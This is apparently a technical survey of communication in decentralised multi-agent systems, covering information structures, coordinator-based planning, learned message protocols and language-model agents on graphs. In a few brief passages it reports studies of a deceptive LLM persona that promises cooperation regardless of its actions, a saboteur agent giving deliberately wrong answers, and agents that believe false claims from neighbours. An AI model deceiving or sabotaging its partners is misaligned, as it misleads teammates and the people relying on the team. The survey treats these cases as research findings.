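- In a quasi-classical structure, a decision-maker whose information depends on an earlier decision also knows everything the earlier decision-maker knew. Suppose A receives a signal and moves a box, and B then looks at the box. The structure is quasi-classical if A has also sent B its signal. It isn't classical if B's view of the box is private. In a strictly quasi-classical structure, B would also know A's action.
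- Every other structure is non-classical. If B names a state and C hears only the answer, B has influenced what C knows, but C doesn't know B's signal.

Non-classical information structures give agents a reason to signal. B's best answer depends on how C will interpret it, as in the convention where B names 0 whenever its signal and A's differ.

When A and C each name the state once without hearing from anyone, neither influences the other, so the structure is trivially quasi-classical. Their rules must still be chosen jointly, which Liu and Zhang show is NP-hard even for two agents in a single step. A quasi-classical structure simplifies planning over many steps, but each step may remain hard.

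### A coordinator who sees only what everyone knows

Agents with different information can still base part of their plan on what they share. This is the idea behind the common-information method in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, which uses the coordinator that Chen and Vasal's algorithm lacks. It works as follows:

1. Divide each agent's information into the common information, which every agent has, and the private remainder.
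2. At each step, let a coordinator who sees only the common information give every agent a prescription (a rule from private information to an action).
3. Treat the coordinator as the single agent of a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the environment's state and all the private information, its actions are sets of prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents add to the common information.
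4. Solve this POMDP by working backwards over the coordinator's beliefs.
5. Remove the coordinator. Its choices depend only on common information, so every agent can compute them and apply its own prescription.

Suppose A and B are neighbours and must both name a state that flips with probability 0.1 between steps. At each step, each agent receives a new signal that is right with probability 0.8, and the team earns 1 if both answers are right. Each agent sees the other's signal one step late, so its only private information is its latest signal.

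An agent has four possible prescriptions: always name 0, always name 1, follow the signal, or name its opposite. The coordinator chooses a prescription for each agent, so it has 16 pairs to choose from. Let p be the probability it assigns to state 1 before the new signals arrive. The agents succeed with probability p if both always name 1, 1 − p if both always name 0, and 0.64 if both follow their signals. No other pair does better than the best of these. The coordinator should therefore tell both agents to follow their signals if p is between 0.36 and 0.64, and otherwise to name the more probable state. The answers don't affect the state or the later signals, so the best choice at each step is also best in the long run.

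At the first step p is 0.5, and the team earns 0.64 on average. If both signals are 1, exchanging them raises the common belief to 0.941, and the possible flip then lowers it to 0.853. Both agents therefore name 1 at the second step, whatever they see. The signals agree with probability 0.68, so the expected reward at the second step is 0.68 × 0.853 + 0.32 × 0.64 ≈ 0.785, compared with 0.64 without sharing and 0.877 with instant sharing.

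At the third step, an agent may have to act against its own belief. Suppose the second pair of signals disagreed, so the common belief in state 1 is 0.782. If A now sees a 0, its own belief in state 1 falls to 0.473. A should still name 1, because B will name 1 and both will be right with probability 0.473. If A named 0, they would certainly fail.

The method also reduces the number of candidates to evaluate. Over three steps, each agent's policy has 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 entries, one for each combination of shared history and private signal, so there are 2⁸⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ pairs of policies. The coordinator evaluates 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of 21 shared histories, or 336 evaluations in all.

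The benefit of sharing shrinks quickly as more information stays private. With a delay of k steps, each agent has k private signals with 2^k possible combinations, so there are 2^(2^k) prescriptions for each agent: 16 for k = 2, 256 for k = 3 and about 4.3 billion for k = 5. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator has to choose every rule in advance, which is the original problem.

The coordinator's belief can also depend on its past prescriptions. For example, if the agents share their answers but not their signals, an answer reveals a signal only if the prescription made the answer depend on the signal. The coordinator then has to weigh a prescription's immediate reward against the information it will reveal. This trade-off doesn't arise in the example with delayed signals, because the agents share their signals whatever they answered.

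### Informative sensors and shared histories

A coordinator with a POMDP still has a PSPACE-hard problem in general, because the number of common histories grows exponentially with time. Liu and Zhang therefore add a condition on the sensors, called γ-observability. For any two beliefs b and b′ about the state, the resulting probabilities of the joint observations must satisfy

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

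where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If γ is 1, observations separate beliefs as well as seeing the state would. If no positive γ works, two different beliefs can lead to exactly the same observations. For the line A–B–C, one signal gives γ = 0.6 and three pooled signals give 0.792.

Only the pooled observations have to meet the condition. In the example with two private coins, a single coin gives γ = 0, but both together give γ = 1.

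Errors in the agents' old belief fade after enough informative observations, so the coordinator can keep only the most recent part of the common history and still plan almost as well. The length it must keep grows only logarithmically with the problem's size, which makes the number of truncated histories quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a logarithm. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

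Liu and Zhang prove that an approximate equilibrium can be found in quasi-polynomial time if the sensors meet this condition and the agents share in one of five ways:

- Everyone shares everything one step late.
- Everyone shares everything at once.
- One of two agents shares at once and the other one step late, and both see all past actions.
- Only one agent's actions affect the state, and that agent shares its observations at once, while the other may share with a longer fixed delay.
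- No agent's actions affect the state, and everyone shares with a fixed delay.

In each case, the coordinator's belief doesn't depend on past prescriptions. If either the sensor condition or the sharing is missing, finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. With sharing but without the sensor condition, the problem is still an ordinary POMDP. With good sensors but no sharing, the only agent that sees the state may have no useful actions, and the other agent then faces a POMDP by itself.

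The agents can also learn these policies from experience. The number of samples they need is at most on the order of

(AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(SHO/γε))

where S is the number of states, A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, H is the number of steps, ε is the allowed error and C is a constant. Halving γ multiplies the exponent by more than 16. A and O also grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the result is mainly a statement about what is possible in principle.

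An equilibrium may also be a poor policy, as when both agents always name 0. To find the best joint policy, the planner has to solve the NP-hard choice of prescriptions at every step. Liu and Zhang give three conditions that make this easy:

- At each step only one agent affects the state, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for the agents.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that each agent in some order knows everything the previous one knows.
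- The state, observations and rewards split into independent parts, one per agent.

The naming task with one-step delay meets none of these conditions, since the agents share one hidden state and have to be right together. Each agent has only four prescriptions, so a planner can compare all the pairs, but this becomes impractical as the private information grows.

### Learning what to share

In those results, a fixed protocol determines what the agents share. Liu and colleagues let the agents choose some of what they share. Each step begins with baseline sharing, such as passing on everything one step late. Each agent then chooses which further pieces of its private information to send to all the others, and then the agents act. The team maximises its reward minus the communication cost. In the semi-decentralised POMDP, by contrast, the environment determines when agents can share.

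If the baseline structure is non-classical, finding a near-optimal joint policy is PSPACE-hard even with informative sensors. Sharing could make the structure simpler, but a high enough cost prevents it. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a quasi-classical baseline and ask when additional sharing preserves it. They impose three conditions, and show that planning is hard again if any one of them is missing:

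- Agents decide what to send using only common information. If a decision to send could depend on a private signal, the decision itself would carry information, and planning would be NP-hard. The content of a message may still be private information.
- If an action doesn't affect the state, no agent may share it or use it later. Otherwise an agent could use harmless actions as a code for its private signal. Without this condition, planning is NP-hard.
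- For each agent, the observations of all the other agents together must distinguish any two beliefs about the state. Otherwise an agent could change the state without the others noticing, and sharing its action later would influence them although they don't know what it knew. Without this condition, planning is PSPACE-hard.

The restriction to common information rules out some good policies, such as having B send a costly message only when its signal agrees with A's.

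Under the three conditions, the algorithm turns the problem into one that Liu and Zhang's method can solve:

1. It splits each step into a communication step and an action step, which gives a Dec-POMDP with twice as many steps.
2. It adds to the common information the state-changing actions of any agent whose information is already common. The structure is now strictly quasi-classical, and the coordinator's belief no longer depends on past policies. The best value doesn't change, because the agents could have worked out these actions from the policies.
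3. It restores the private information at the communication steps, but still doesn't let the agents use it to decide what to send.
4. It truncates the common history and works backwards, choosing the best prescriptions for each truncated history.

Planning and learning then take quasi-polynomial time for several kinds of baseline sharing, provided that choosing prescriptions in each action step is tractable.

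Liu and colleagues tested the approach on the decentralised tiger problem and on a task in which two agents meet on a 3 × 3 grid. The baseline was one-step delay, and each additional item shared carried a penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the average total reward minus communication penalties over 20 runs.

| Task | Steps | Baseline only | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
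|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| | 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Meeting | 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| | 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In the tiger problem, the results improve steadily as the cost of sharing falls. In the meeting task, the agents shared nothing extra at a cost of 0.1 and gained from sharing at lower costs. But over ten steps, full sharing at zero cost gave by far the worst result. Extra information can't make the best policy worse, so learning must have failed there, perhaps because full sharing leaves many more histories to learn about. The results therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the value of sharing.

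### When a message reaches only a neighbour

Liu and colleagues assume that anything an agent shares becomes common information, so if one agent knows another's past observation, all agents must know it. This assumption fails on the graph A–B–C as soon as A sends its signal to B. The signal is then neither private to A nor common to all three, and it becomes common only after B relays it to C.

Suppose each agent gets a new signal at every step and messages travel one hop per step. At step t:

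- A knows its own signals from t and t − 1, and B's from t − 1.
- B knows its own signal from t, and everyone's from t − 1.
- C knows its own signals from t and t − 1, and B's from t − 1.
- All three know everything up to t − 2.

A coordinator can still work with the signals up to t − 2 and treat the rest as private, but this ignores much of what the agents have in common. A's private signals can take 8 values, B's 16 and C's 8. With two actions each, there are 2⁸ × 2¹⁶ × 2⁸ = 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion combinations of prescriptions for each shared history. If every signal reached everyone after one step, there would be only 64 combinations. On a line of 100 agents, only signals at least 99 steps old would be known to everyone.

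Dave and Malikopoulos (2019), in *The Prescription Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control with Word-of-Mouth Communication*, developed a method for agents in a directed graph with a fixed delay on every link, where each agent's observations and actions reach every other agent along the fastest path. Agents relay the observations themselves, so they don't face the hard problem of drawing inferences from their neighbours' beliefs. Each agent computes prescriptions for the others from everything that both it and they know, instead of relying on one coordinator who knows only the common information.

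Their introductory example matches the line after signals have been passed once towards C. A knows its own signal, B knows A's and its own, and C knows all three. Each chooses one of two actions, and the cost depends on the state and all three actions. A has 4 possible policies, B has 16 and C has 256, so there are 16,384 combinations. A coordinator that knows only A's signal evaluates 128 combinations for each of the signal's two values, or 256 in all.

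Planning from B's viewpoint takes 64 evaluations. For each value of A's signal, each action A might take and each value of B's signal, the planner finds the best action for B and the best rule for C. It then picks A's best action for each value of A's signal. Dave and Malikopoulos describe the four combinations of A's and B's signals as fully separate problems, which would wrongly let A's action depend on B's signal. Fixing A's action first avoids this and still takes 64 evaluations.

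### Information that keeps up with influence

An information structure can be quasi-classical even if no information is common to all agents. For example, if a truck's braking affects the truck behind it one step later, the truck behind only needs to know by then what the braking truck knew when it braked. Control theorists call quasi-classical structures partially nested. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that when an LQG problem has a partially nested structure, each agent's best action is a linear function of what it knows.

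On a graph, partial nesting requires information to travel at least as fast as influence. *Optimal Distributed Controller Design with Communication Delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Alam and Gattami, 2013) applies this to three heavy trucks driving close together to save fuel. Each truck changes the air drag on its neighbours one step later, and messages also move one truck per step. The trucks know what A, B and C know in the list above, but with exact states instead of signals. The best controller estimates the current state from the data that all three trucks have, which is two steps old, and acts on this estimate as a central controller would. Each truck then adds corrections based on the newer data it has.

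*Optimal Decentralized State-Feedback Control with Sparsity and Delays* (Lamperski and Lessard, 2013) solves the problem for any directed graph with fixed delays, including graphs where some agents never hear from others. The method sorts past random disturbances by which agents have had time to learn of them. On A–B–C, a disturbance at A is known first to A, then to A and B, and then to all three. One at B is known first to B and then to everyone, and one at C is known first to C, then to B and C, and then to everyone. This gives six groups of agents. Because the disturbances are independent, each group has its own small optimisation problem. Each agent adds up the actions for the groups it belongs to, which for A is three.

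The controller's memory doesn't grow with time, but simulating a long delay takes extra relay nodes, which make that memory larger. The planner also has to know the whole graph and all the dynamics in advance. *On the Sample Complexity of Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2021) considers the learning version, in which the dynamics are unknown.

These controllers observe exact states. *Optimal Control for LQG Systems on Graphs* (Nayyar and Lessard, 2014) gives a similar solution for noisy sensors, on graphs where influence and information flow along the same edges and at most one directed path joins any two nodes. Each agent has to estimate only the states of agents it hears from or can affect. Nayyar and Lessard note that no efficient method covers all partially nested problems. When a problem is not partially nested, the best policies may be nonlinear, and agents can gain by signalling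 through their actions.

In a Dec-POMDP, influence often travels faster than information, because the agents act on one hidden state. If A's action changes the state, C's observation may reflect it one step later, but A's information needs two steps to reach C, so the structure is non-classical. For the same reason, Liu and Zhang allow delays longer than one step only if no agent affects the state, or if the only agent that does has no private information. In networked MDPs such as Qu and colleagues', influence moves one hop per step, so the structure would be quasi-classical if the agents relayed their states and actions at the same speed. But Ho and Chu's result doesn't apply to finite sets of states and actions, so choosing the rules at each step could still be NP-hard.

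The original task on A–B–C is quasi-classical if the agents forward their signals automatically, because no decision affects what anyone learns. If B chooses what to send to C based on its own signal, the message influences C without conveying everything B knew, and the structure becomes non-classical.

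## Learned messages and messages in plain language

In the models so far, the designer decided whether a message stood for a signal, a probability or an answer. In most of the systems below, a message is a vector of numbers that gets its meaning from training. Language-model agents send text, whose meaning comes mostly from what the models learned before they joined a team.

### One step of a learned protocol

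Most of these systems share a scheme that Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write out in equations. Each agent i has a memory h_i, a vector that stands in for its history. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It encodes its new observation as a vector e_i.
2. It combines the messages m_j from the previous step into one vector, c_i = Σ_j α_ij m_j.
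3. It updates its memory with an LSTM, a neural network that learns what to keep from step to step: h_i′ = LSTM(e_i + c_i, h_i).
4. It chooses an action with probabilities that depend on h_i′.
5. It sends its new memory to the others, or stays silent.

DIAL and CommNet, both from 2016, were among the first of these systems. DIAL passed training signals back through the channel from receiver to sender. CommNet gave each agent the plain average of the others' memories. TarMAC (2019) introduced attention, in which the receiver weights each message by α_ij, computed from its own memory and that message. NeurComm (2020), designed for agents on a fixed graph such as a city's traffic lights, keeps neighbours' messages separate by concatenating them and adds a description of each sender's current policy.

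Attention helps when only a few messages matter. If one of ten neighbours has seen the target, a plain average divides its message by ten, while attention can give it nearly all the weight. But attention weights sum to one, so attention still computes a weighted average, which does not add up independent evidence.

### How the receiver's error trains the sender

The line A–B–C shows how training can give a message its meaning. Let x_i be +1 if agent i's signal was 1 and −1 if it was 0. A sends x_A to B, B sends C the number m = w_A x_A + w_B x_B, and C assigns log-odds z = v m + w_C x_C to state 1. Training must find the four weights w_A, w_B, w_C and v.

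Suppose the true state s is available during training, and the loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability that C gave to it. If p is C's probability of state 1, the derivative of L with respect to z is p − s. By the chain rule, B's weight on A's signal receives the gradient

∂L/∂w_A = (∂L/∂m)(∂m/∂w_A) = (p − s) v x_A

C's side of the network computes ∂L/∂m, from which B learns how its message should have differed. Suppose w_A is still 0, v is 1, and w_B and w_C are ln 4. If the state is 1, A and B received 1 and C received 0, then p is 0.5 and ∂L/∂m is −0.5, so a larger message would have been better and training raises w_A. Some other combinations of signals lower w_A, but the average gradient with respect to w_A is about −0.14, so it rises overall. The average loss is lowest when v w_A, v w_B and w_C all equal ln 4, at which point the agents have learned the belief message without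 being given it.

Only the products of B's weights and C's v matter, so B could use weights of −2 ln 4 if C used v = −½. A partner from another training run would take evidence for state 1 in B's messages as evidence for state 0.

Learning can also fail to start. B gets no gradient if C ignores the message (v = 0), and C gets no gradient for v if B always sends 0, so when both are true, neither weight changes. When the only feedback is a shared reward, it is also harder to tell whether a message helped. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) lists this difficulty among the reasons learned protocols often need a lot of experience and turn out brittle.

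Rounding a message to 0 or 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a one-bit message passes back no useful gradient. DIAL therefore sends real numbers during training and rounds them only during execution.

### When to stay silent

The decision to send is also a yes-or-no choice. IC3Net, a successor of CommNet, multiplies each outgoing memory by a gate of 0 or 1. It trains the gate with REINFORCE, which tries both choices and makes the one followed by more reward more likely, but whose gradient estimates are noisy.

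In *When to Communicate*, Kaman replaces this gate with a fixed rule. A small layer turns each agent's memory into a probability distribution b_i over eight unnamed categories, and agents i and j communicate if their distributions from the previous step differ enough:

Σ_k b_i(k) ln(b_i(k)/b_j(k)) > ε

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are equal. If A and B in the line assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to state 1, the divergence would be 0.83, so with ε = 0.5 they would communicate. If both assigned 0.8, they would stay silent, although their signals together justify 0.941. They lose nothing by staying silent only if they have learned that silence means agreement.

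Kaman tested the gate on predators that see only adjacent cells and must find a stationary prey. With ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid, the gate with ε = 0.5 had a success rate of 42 per cent and took 73.8 steps on average, against 31 per cent and 75.3 steps for IC3Net. CommNet and agents without messages never succeeded. With five predators on a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net had a success rate of 88.6 per cent, and the gate reached at most 87.4 per cent at any threshold. The IC3Net baseline on the large grid was weak, since IC3Net's developers reported 52.4 steps there, which Kaman could not reproduce.

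The design also has problems:

- An agent needs the others' latest distributions to apply the rule, so they have to send eight numbers at every step to decide whether to send a memory of 128.
- All distributions start out uniform, so their divergence is zero and nobody communicates at the first step. Kaman states that everybody does.
- The distributions feed only the gate, and a threshold passes no gradient back. As described, the layer that produces them would therefore keep its random starting weights.

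In a third task, where three agents spread out over landmarks, the gate never closed at any threshold. Kaman attributes a gain of about 12 reward points over IC3Net to the distributions themselves. But if the gate was always open, the threshold could not have affected the results, yet those for ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 differ by 19 points, so the 12-point gain may be chance.

### Training messages to be informative

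Training on reward alone reinforces only what helps now, so an agent may forget information that its teammates need. Huang and colleagues also train each agent to predict every agent's movements and future rewards from its memory, adding the squared prediction errors to the usual loss. Each agent sends its memory as its message, so its teammates receive whatever it retains for these predictions. A central controller supplies the true values during training, and the agents drop the prediction layers afterwards. This improved performance by 16 per cent on average in a predator–prey game and a football simulation.

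Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, train messages to help predict the agent's own next observation. They justify this with a theorem that the next observation is no more uncertain given past observations and messages than given past observations alone. This holds for any message, including random noise, so it does not show that the messages are informative. The experiments are better evidence, since only this method and CommNet solved the task when predators lost a lot of reward for attacking prey alone.

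### Messages that arrive damaged or not at all

Pina and colleagues also compress their messages, which are ten numbers long. The sender rewrites each message as weights on cosine waves and transmits only some of the weights, and the receiver reconstructs an approximation. At 40 per cent compression, the sender transmits six numbers. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned the tasks. In one StarCraft battle, they still performed far better than agents without messages.

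These agents trained with the damage they would later face. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a team trained with perfect communication and leaves its networks unchanged. It adds a module called Herald to each receiver. Herald replaces a lost message with a prediction based on earlier messages and those that did arrive, and a measure of confidence. It learns to imitate what the team does when every message arrives, first on recorded battles and then on battles in which its own predictions affect what happens.

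The table shows win rates in StarCraft battles when each message is lost with probability 0.9, so an agent receives a message from a given teammate once every ten steps on average.

| Team | Nothing lost | Herald | Reuse last message | Leave out lost messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 81.8 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 5 agents of two types | 80.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
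| 3 agents | 93.0 | 91.6 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 5 agents against 6 | 39.3 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 agents in a corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

Averaged over the five battles, Herald keeps 92.1 per cent of the win rate achieved with perfect communication, and a team without messages keeps 44 per cent. The team without messages had learned to depend on them in training, so a team trained without them would probably do better.

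Replacing missing messages with poor substitutes can be worse than leaving them out. When five agents fight six, reusing old messages gives a lower win rate than having none. Hu and colleagues also used the team's own model of how the battle develops to fill the gaps, and this did worse than sending nothing in four of the five battles.

Herald also checks incoming messages for tampering. It compares each message with the one it predicted and with the other teammates' messages, and treats suspicious ones as lost.

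### What a learned message contains

Suppose B's message to C is a vector that nobody has defined. An observer can vary the signals of A and B and see how it changes:

- If it depends only on B's signal, it carries B's observation.
- If it is the same whether A received 1 and B received 0 or the other way round, but different when both received 1, it carries a belief. The two mixed cases both lead to a belief of 0.5.
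- If it differs in all four cases, it carries both observations.
- If it follows B's next answer even when B's belief is 0.5 and B chooses by tossing a coin, it carries an intention.

In larger systems, researchers look for statistical versions of these patterns. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) found that distances between messages had a similar structure to distances between the true positions of a moving point, so the messages captured the state of the environment, although each agent saw only part of it. Pina and colleagues plotted the messages of two agents that had to take turns in a narrow corridor, and found a distinct message at each time step. This is weaker evidence that the messages describe what the agents see, because messages that encoded only the step number would produce the same plot.

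To show that a receiver uses the information in a message, researchers have to alter the message, because finding the information there is not enough. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) does this with agents that find paths through mazes. The agents exchange a memory and an intention, which they revise over several rounds. In separate tests, the agents sent no intentions, sent only their initial ones, or received messages shuffled between senders. The team's success depended on sending the revised intentions.

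*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measures how much a language model's message reveals about whether it will cooperate in the next round of a game. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the action, which is at most one bit here. The value was about 0.5 bits for two of the personas the models played, and 0.02 for a deceptive one, which usually promised cooperation whatever it did next. The measure doesn't reliably identify liars, though, because an agent that always did the opposite of what it announced would score as high as an honest one.

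### Agents that write to each other

Language-model agents can communicate without training together, because they already share a language. Their messages can still leave out what the receiver needs. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, using tasks where they could compute the exact Bayesian answer.

In one task, three agents each had a sensor reading that was right with probability 0.7. They reported probabilities, and a formula combined these and removed the shared evidence. This gave the exact pooled belief in all 32 cases, as in A–B–C, where the signals are independent given the state. In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew what had been delivered. There were 44 correct answers out of 60 when the agents reported probabilities, and 60 out of 60 when they reported facts. Part of this task has the same structure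 as the two private coins, because each agent may find a match equally likely whatever it has seen.

Agents can save a lot of text if one first asks for what it needs. In one test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries, and another knew which entry mattered. With a limit of 64 tokens (units of text about the size of a short word), agents that asked before answering were right in all 100 cases. When the table holder instead sent as many entries as would fit, 74 answers were correct. The advantage of asking disappeared when the sender wrote the table in a compact code, because the whole table then fitted.

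A model can misread a message even when the message is complete. With 1,024 entries, the coded table fitted into 256 tokens, but the receiving model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it read the table correctly in all 25.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare messages that name an action with messages that give probabilities. In their theoretical example, Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂, where each b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Action 1 is right with probability

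0.5 + 0.2 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.1 b₁b₂b₃

If b₁ is +1, Alice first believes 0.7. Bob then believes 0.85 or 0.55, depending on b₂. He prefers action 1 in both cases, so Alice can't infer b₂ from his choice, but she can infer it from his probability. Exchanging actions leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time, whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. After three rounds of exchanging probabilities, the agents know the exact value.

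Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of language models a 6 × 6 maze, with half of the cells hidden from each. For three of the four models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming an action. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the model was right. After the researchers corrected them with a small network trained on 100 other mazes, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model. Some of this gain came from a simple pattern in the mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, overruling any preference for up or left worked about as well as the network.

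When agents passed on their whole response, including the reasoning, the two models tested still solved almost none of the mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85 per cent of the mazes when it saw them whole, so the difficulty was in combining the two partial views.

### Text agents on a fixed graph

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed copies of one language model on graphs with 4, 8 or 16 nodes. Some graphs had a few highly connected hubs, some had tight clusters with short paths between them, and some joined nearby points on a plane. The agents exchanged text with their neighbours in synchronous rounds and then each gave an answer. The table shows the fraction of runs in which the whole network solved the task.

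| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Exactly one agent becomes leader | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Neighbours pair up until no more pairs are possible | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Neighbours choose different groups | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| A smallest-possible set of coordinators touches every edge | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

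In the last task, "smallest-possible" means that no coordinator can be removed. The first task needs the longest communication paths, and the agents got enough rounds for messages to cross the graph and return. It is also the easiest to solve without messages, because copies of one model may favour the same value from the start, so high scores on it are weak evidence that information travels well.

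Performance fell as the graphs grew. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success declined steadily from 20 agents and was close to zero at 100. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, which counts the whole network as failed if one agent is wrong. If each agent were right with probability 0.99 independently, 16 agents would succeed 85 per cent of the time and 100 agents 37 per cent. The transcripts show other causes. Agents often settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. They also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including false claims about the graph. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are an outdated measure of what agents can do.

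*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) varied the graph on more practical tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents that exchange messages as peers, a star with a coordinator at its centre, and a star whose outer agents also communicate with each other. Every system had the same total computation across 260 combinations of team, model and task.

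The best graph depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, the star scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, a team of peers scored 9.2 per cent higher. On planning tasks where each step depends on the previous one, every team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. A single agent has its whole history in one memory, while a team has to compress that history into messages, which use up part of the same budget.

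Errors also grew less in the star. Kim and colleagues estimate that they grew 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked the work and 17.2-fold in teams without communication. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of a task, so teams may be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. The researchers' formula for predicting performance explains only 37 per cent of the variation, though it picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing.

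### Agents that choose their own edges

With a fixed communication graph, agents communicate as much on an easy question as on a hard one. In Jiang, Li and colleagues' *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), language-model agents choose their connections again in each round. The researchers call their model a networked multi-agent Markov decision process. The name is misleading because an agent's next state can depend on more than its neighbours, unlike in Qu and colleagues' model. "Networked" refers to the communication graph G_t, which the agents' actions create.

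In each round, every agent picks one of six actions:

- work alone, which adds no outgoing edge;
- send its output to everyone;
- send a query to one chosen agent;
- collect the outputs of all others;
- pass its output to the next agent for checking;
- debate with one partner, which adds edges in both directions.

The team has two specialists and a reviewer, and another model combines their outputs into the final answer. A small neural network chooses the actions, while the language models stay unchanged. For each agent, the network encodes the question, the agent's identity, the communication so far and the tokens used, mixes in information from the current graph, updates a memory, and produces a value Q_i for each of the six actions.

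Training uses QMIX, an established method for teams with one shared reward. A second network combines the agents' values into a team value Q_tot and obeys the constraint

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising an agent's own Q_i cannot lower the team value, Q_tot, so the agents maximise Q_tot when each picks its own highest-valued action. The reward is accuracy minus a penalty for tokens. In one setting, the full penalty counts as much as 8 percentage points of accuracy.

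The constraint rules out some simple situations. Suppose two agents know the same thing and exactly one should send it. Each agent should then send if the other stays silent and stay silent if the other sends, which no Q_tot that meets the constraint can represent exactly. Jiang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best policy, but they assume finitely many states and a true team value that meets the constraint.

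With the model GPT-OSS-120B, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7 per cent over seven tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics. The model alone scored 48.7, the best earlier method for adapting the graph scored 60.4, and AutoGen, the strongest commercial framework, scored 68.6. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Agent Q-Mix scored 66.9, against 64.9 for the best framework. On 70 reasoning questions, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens, while most other multi-agent systems used between 471,000 and 2.7 million.

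The learned choices look sensible. Agents mostly worked alone on easy coding problems, broadcast on hard mathematics, and used queries and debates on the reasoning questions. When the researchers replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy on those questions fell from 92.9 to 90.0 per cent, while three other systems lost between 8.6 and 10 points. The other two agents had cut most of the saboteur's outgoing edges.

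More agents helped on hard problems, but with diminishing returns. On a difficult mathematics test, one agent scored 18 per cent, four scored 38 and ten scored 41. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same pattern and attributed it to redundant outputs, too little variety and coordination overhead.

Several of the differences are small. The 2.9-point drop under sabotage amounts to two questions out of 70. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the system scored 20.8 per cent and the next best scored 19.2 per cent, a difference of four questions out of 250. Three of the seven tests have only 30 problems each.

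It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing edges. Training covered 50 episodes per subject, and the published procedure makes one update per episode. QMIX computes its learning targets with a delayed copy of the network, which was set to refresh every 200 steps. If a step means an update, the copy kept its random starting values throughout training. The four ablation studies vary the number of agents, training examples and rounds, and the weight on accuracy. None tests the same team with a fixed or random graph, which would separate the effect of the learned edges from that of the roles, prompts and final decision-maker.

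## Messages exchanged only during training

In many models of "networked agents", the agents use the communication graph only during training, to pass value estimates or network parameters to their neighbours. Each agent then acts alone at execution, whereas agents with learned messages keep sending them. Agents cannot use messages sent only during training to share what they observe at execution. However long A, B and C train together, C does not receive A's signal about the current state, so C still names the right state with probability 0.8. But an agent can learn from messages during training how its actions affect the other agents' rewards.

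### Private rewards and no central trainer

An agent that sees only its own reward cannot learn by itself which actions are best for the team. Suppose A, B and C control the traffic lights at three junctions along a road, and all three see all the traffic. If A holds cars back at a busy time, its long-run reward falls by 3, but B's rises by 3 and C's by 12. The average gain is 4, so A should hold cars back for the team's sake, but learning from its own reward alone, it would learn not to.

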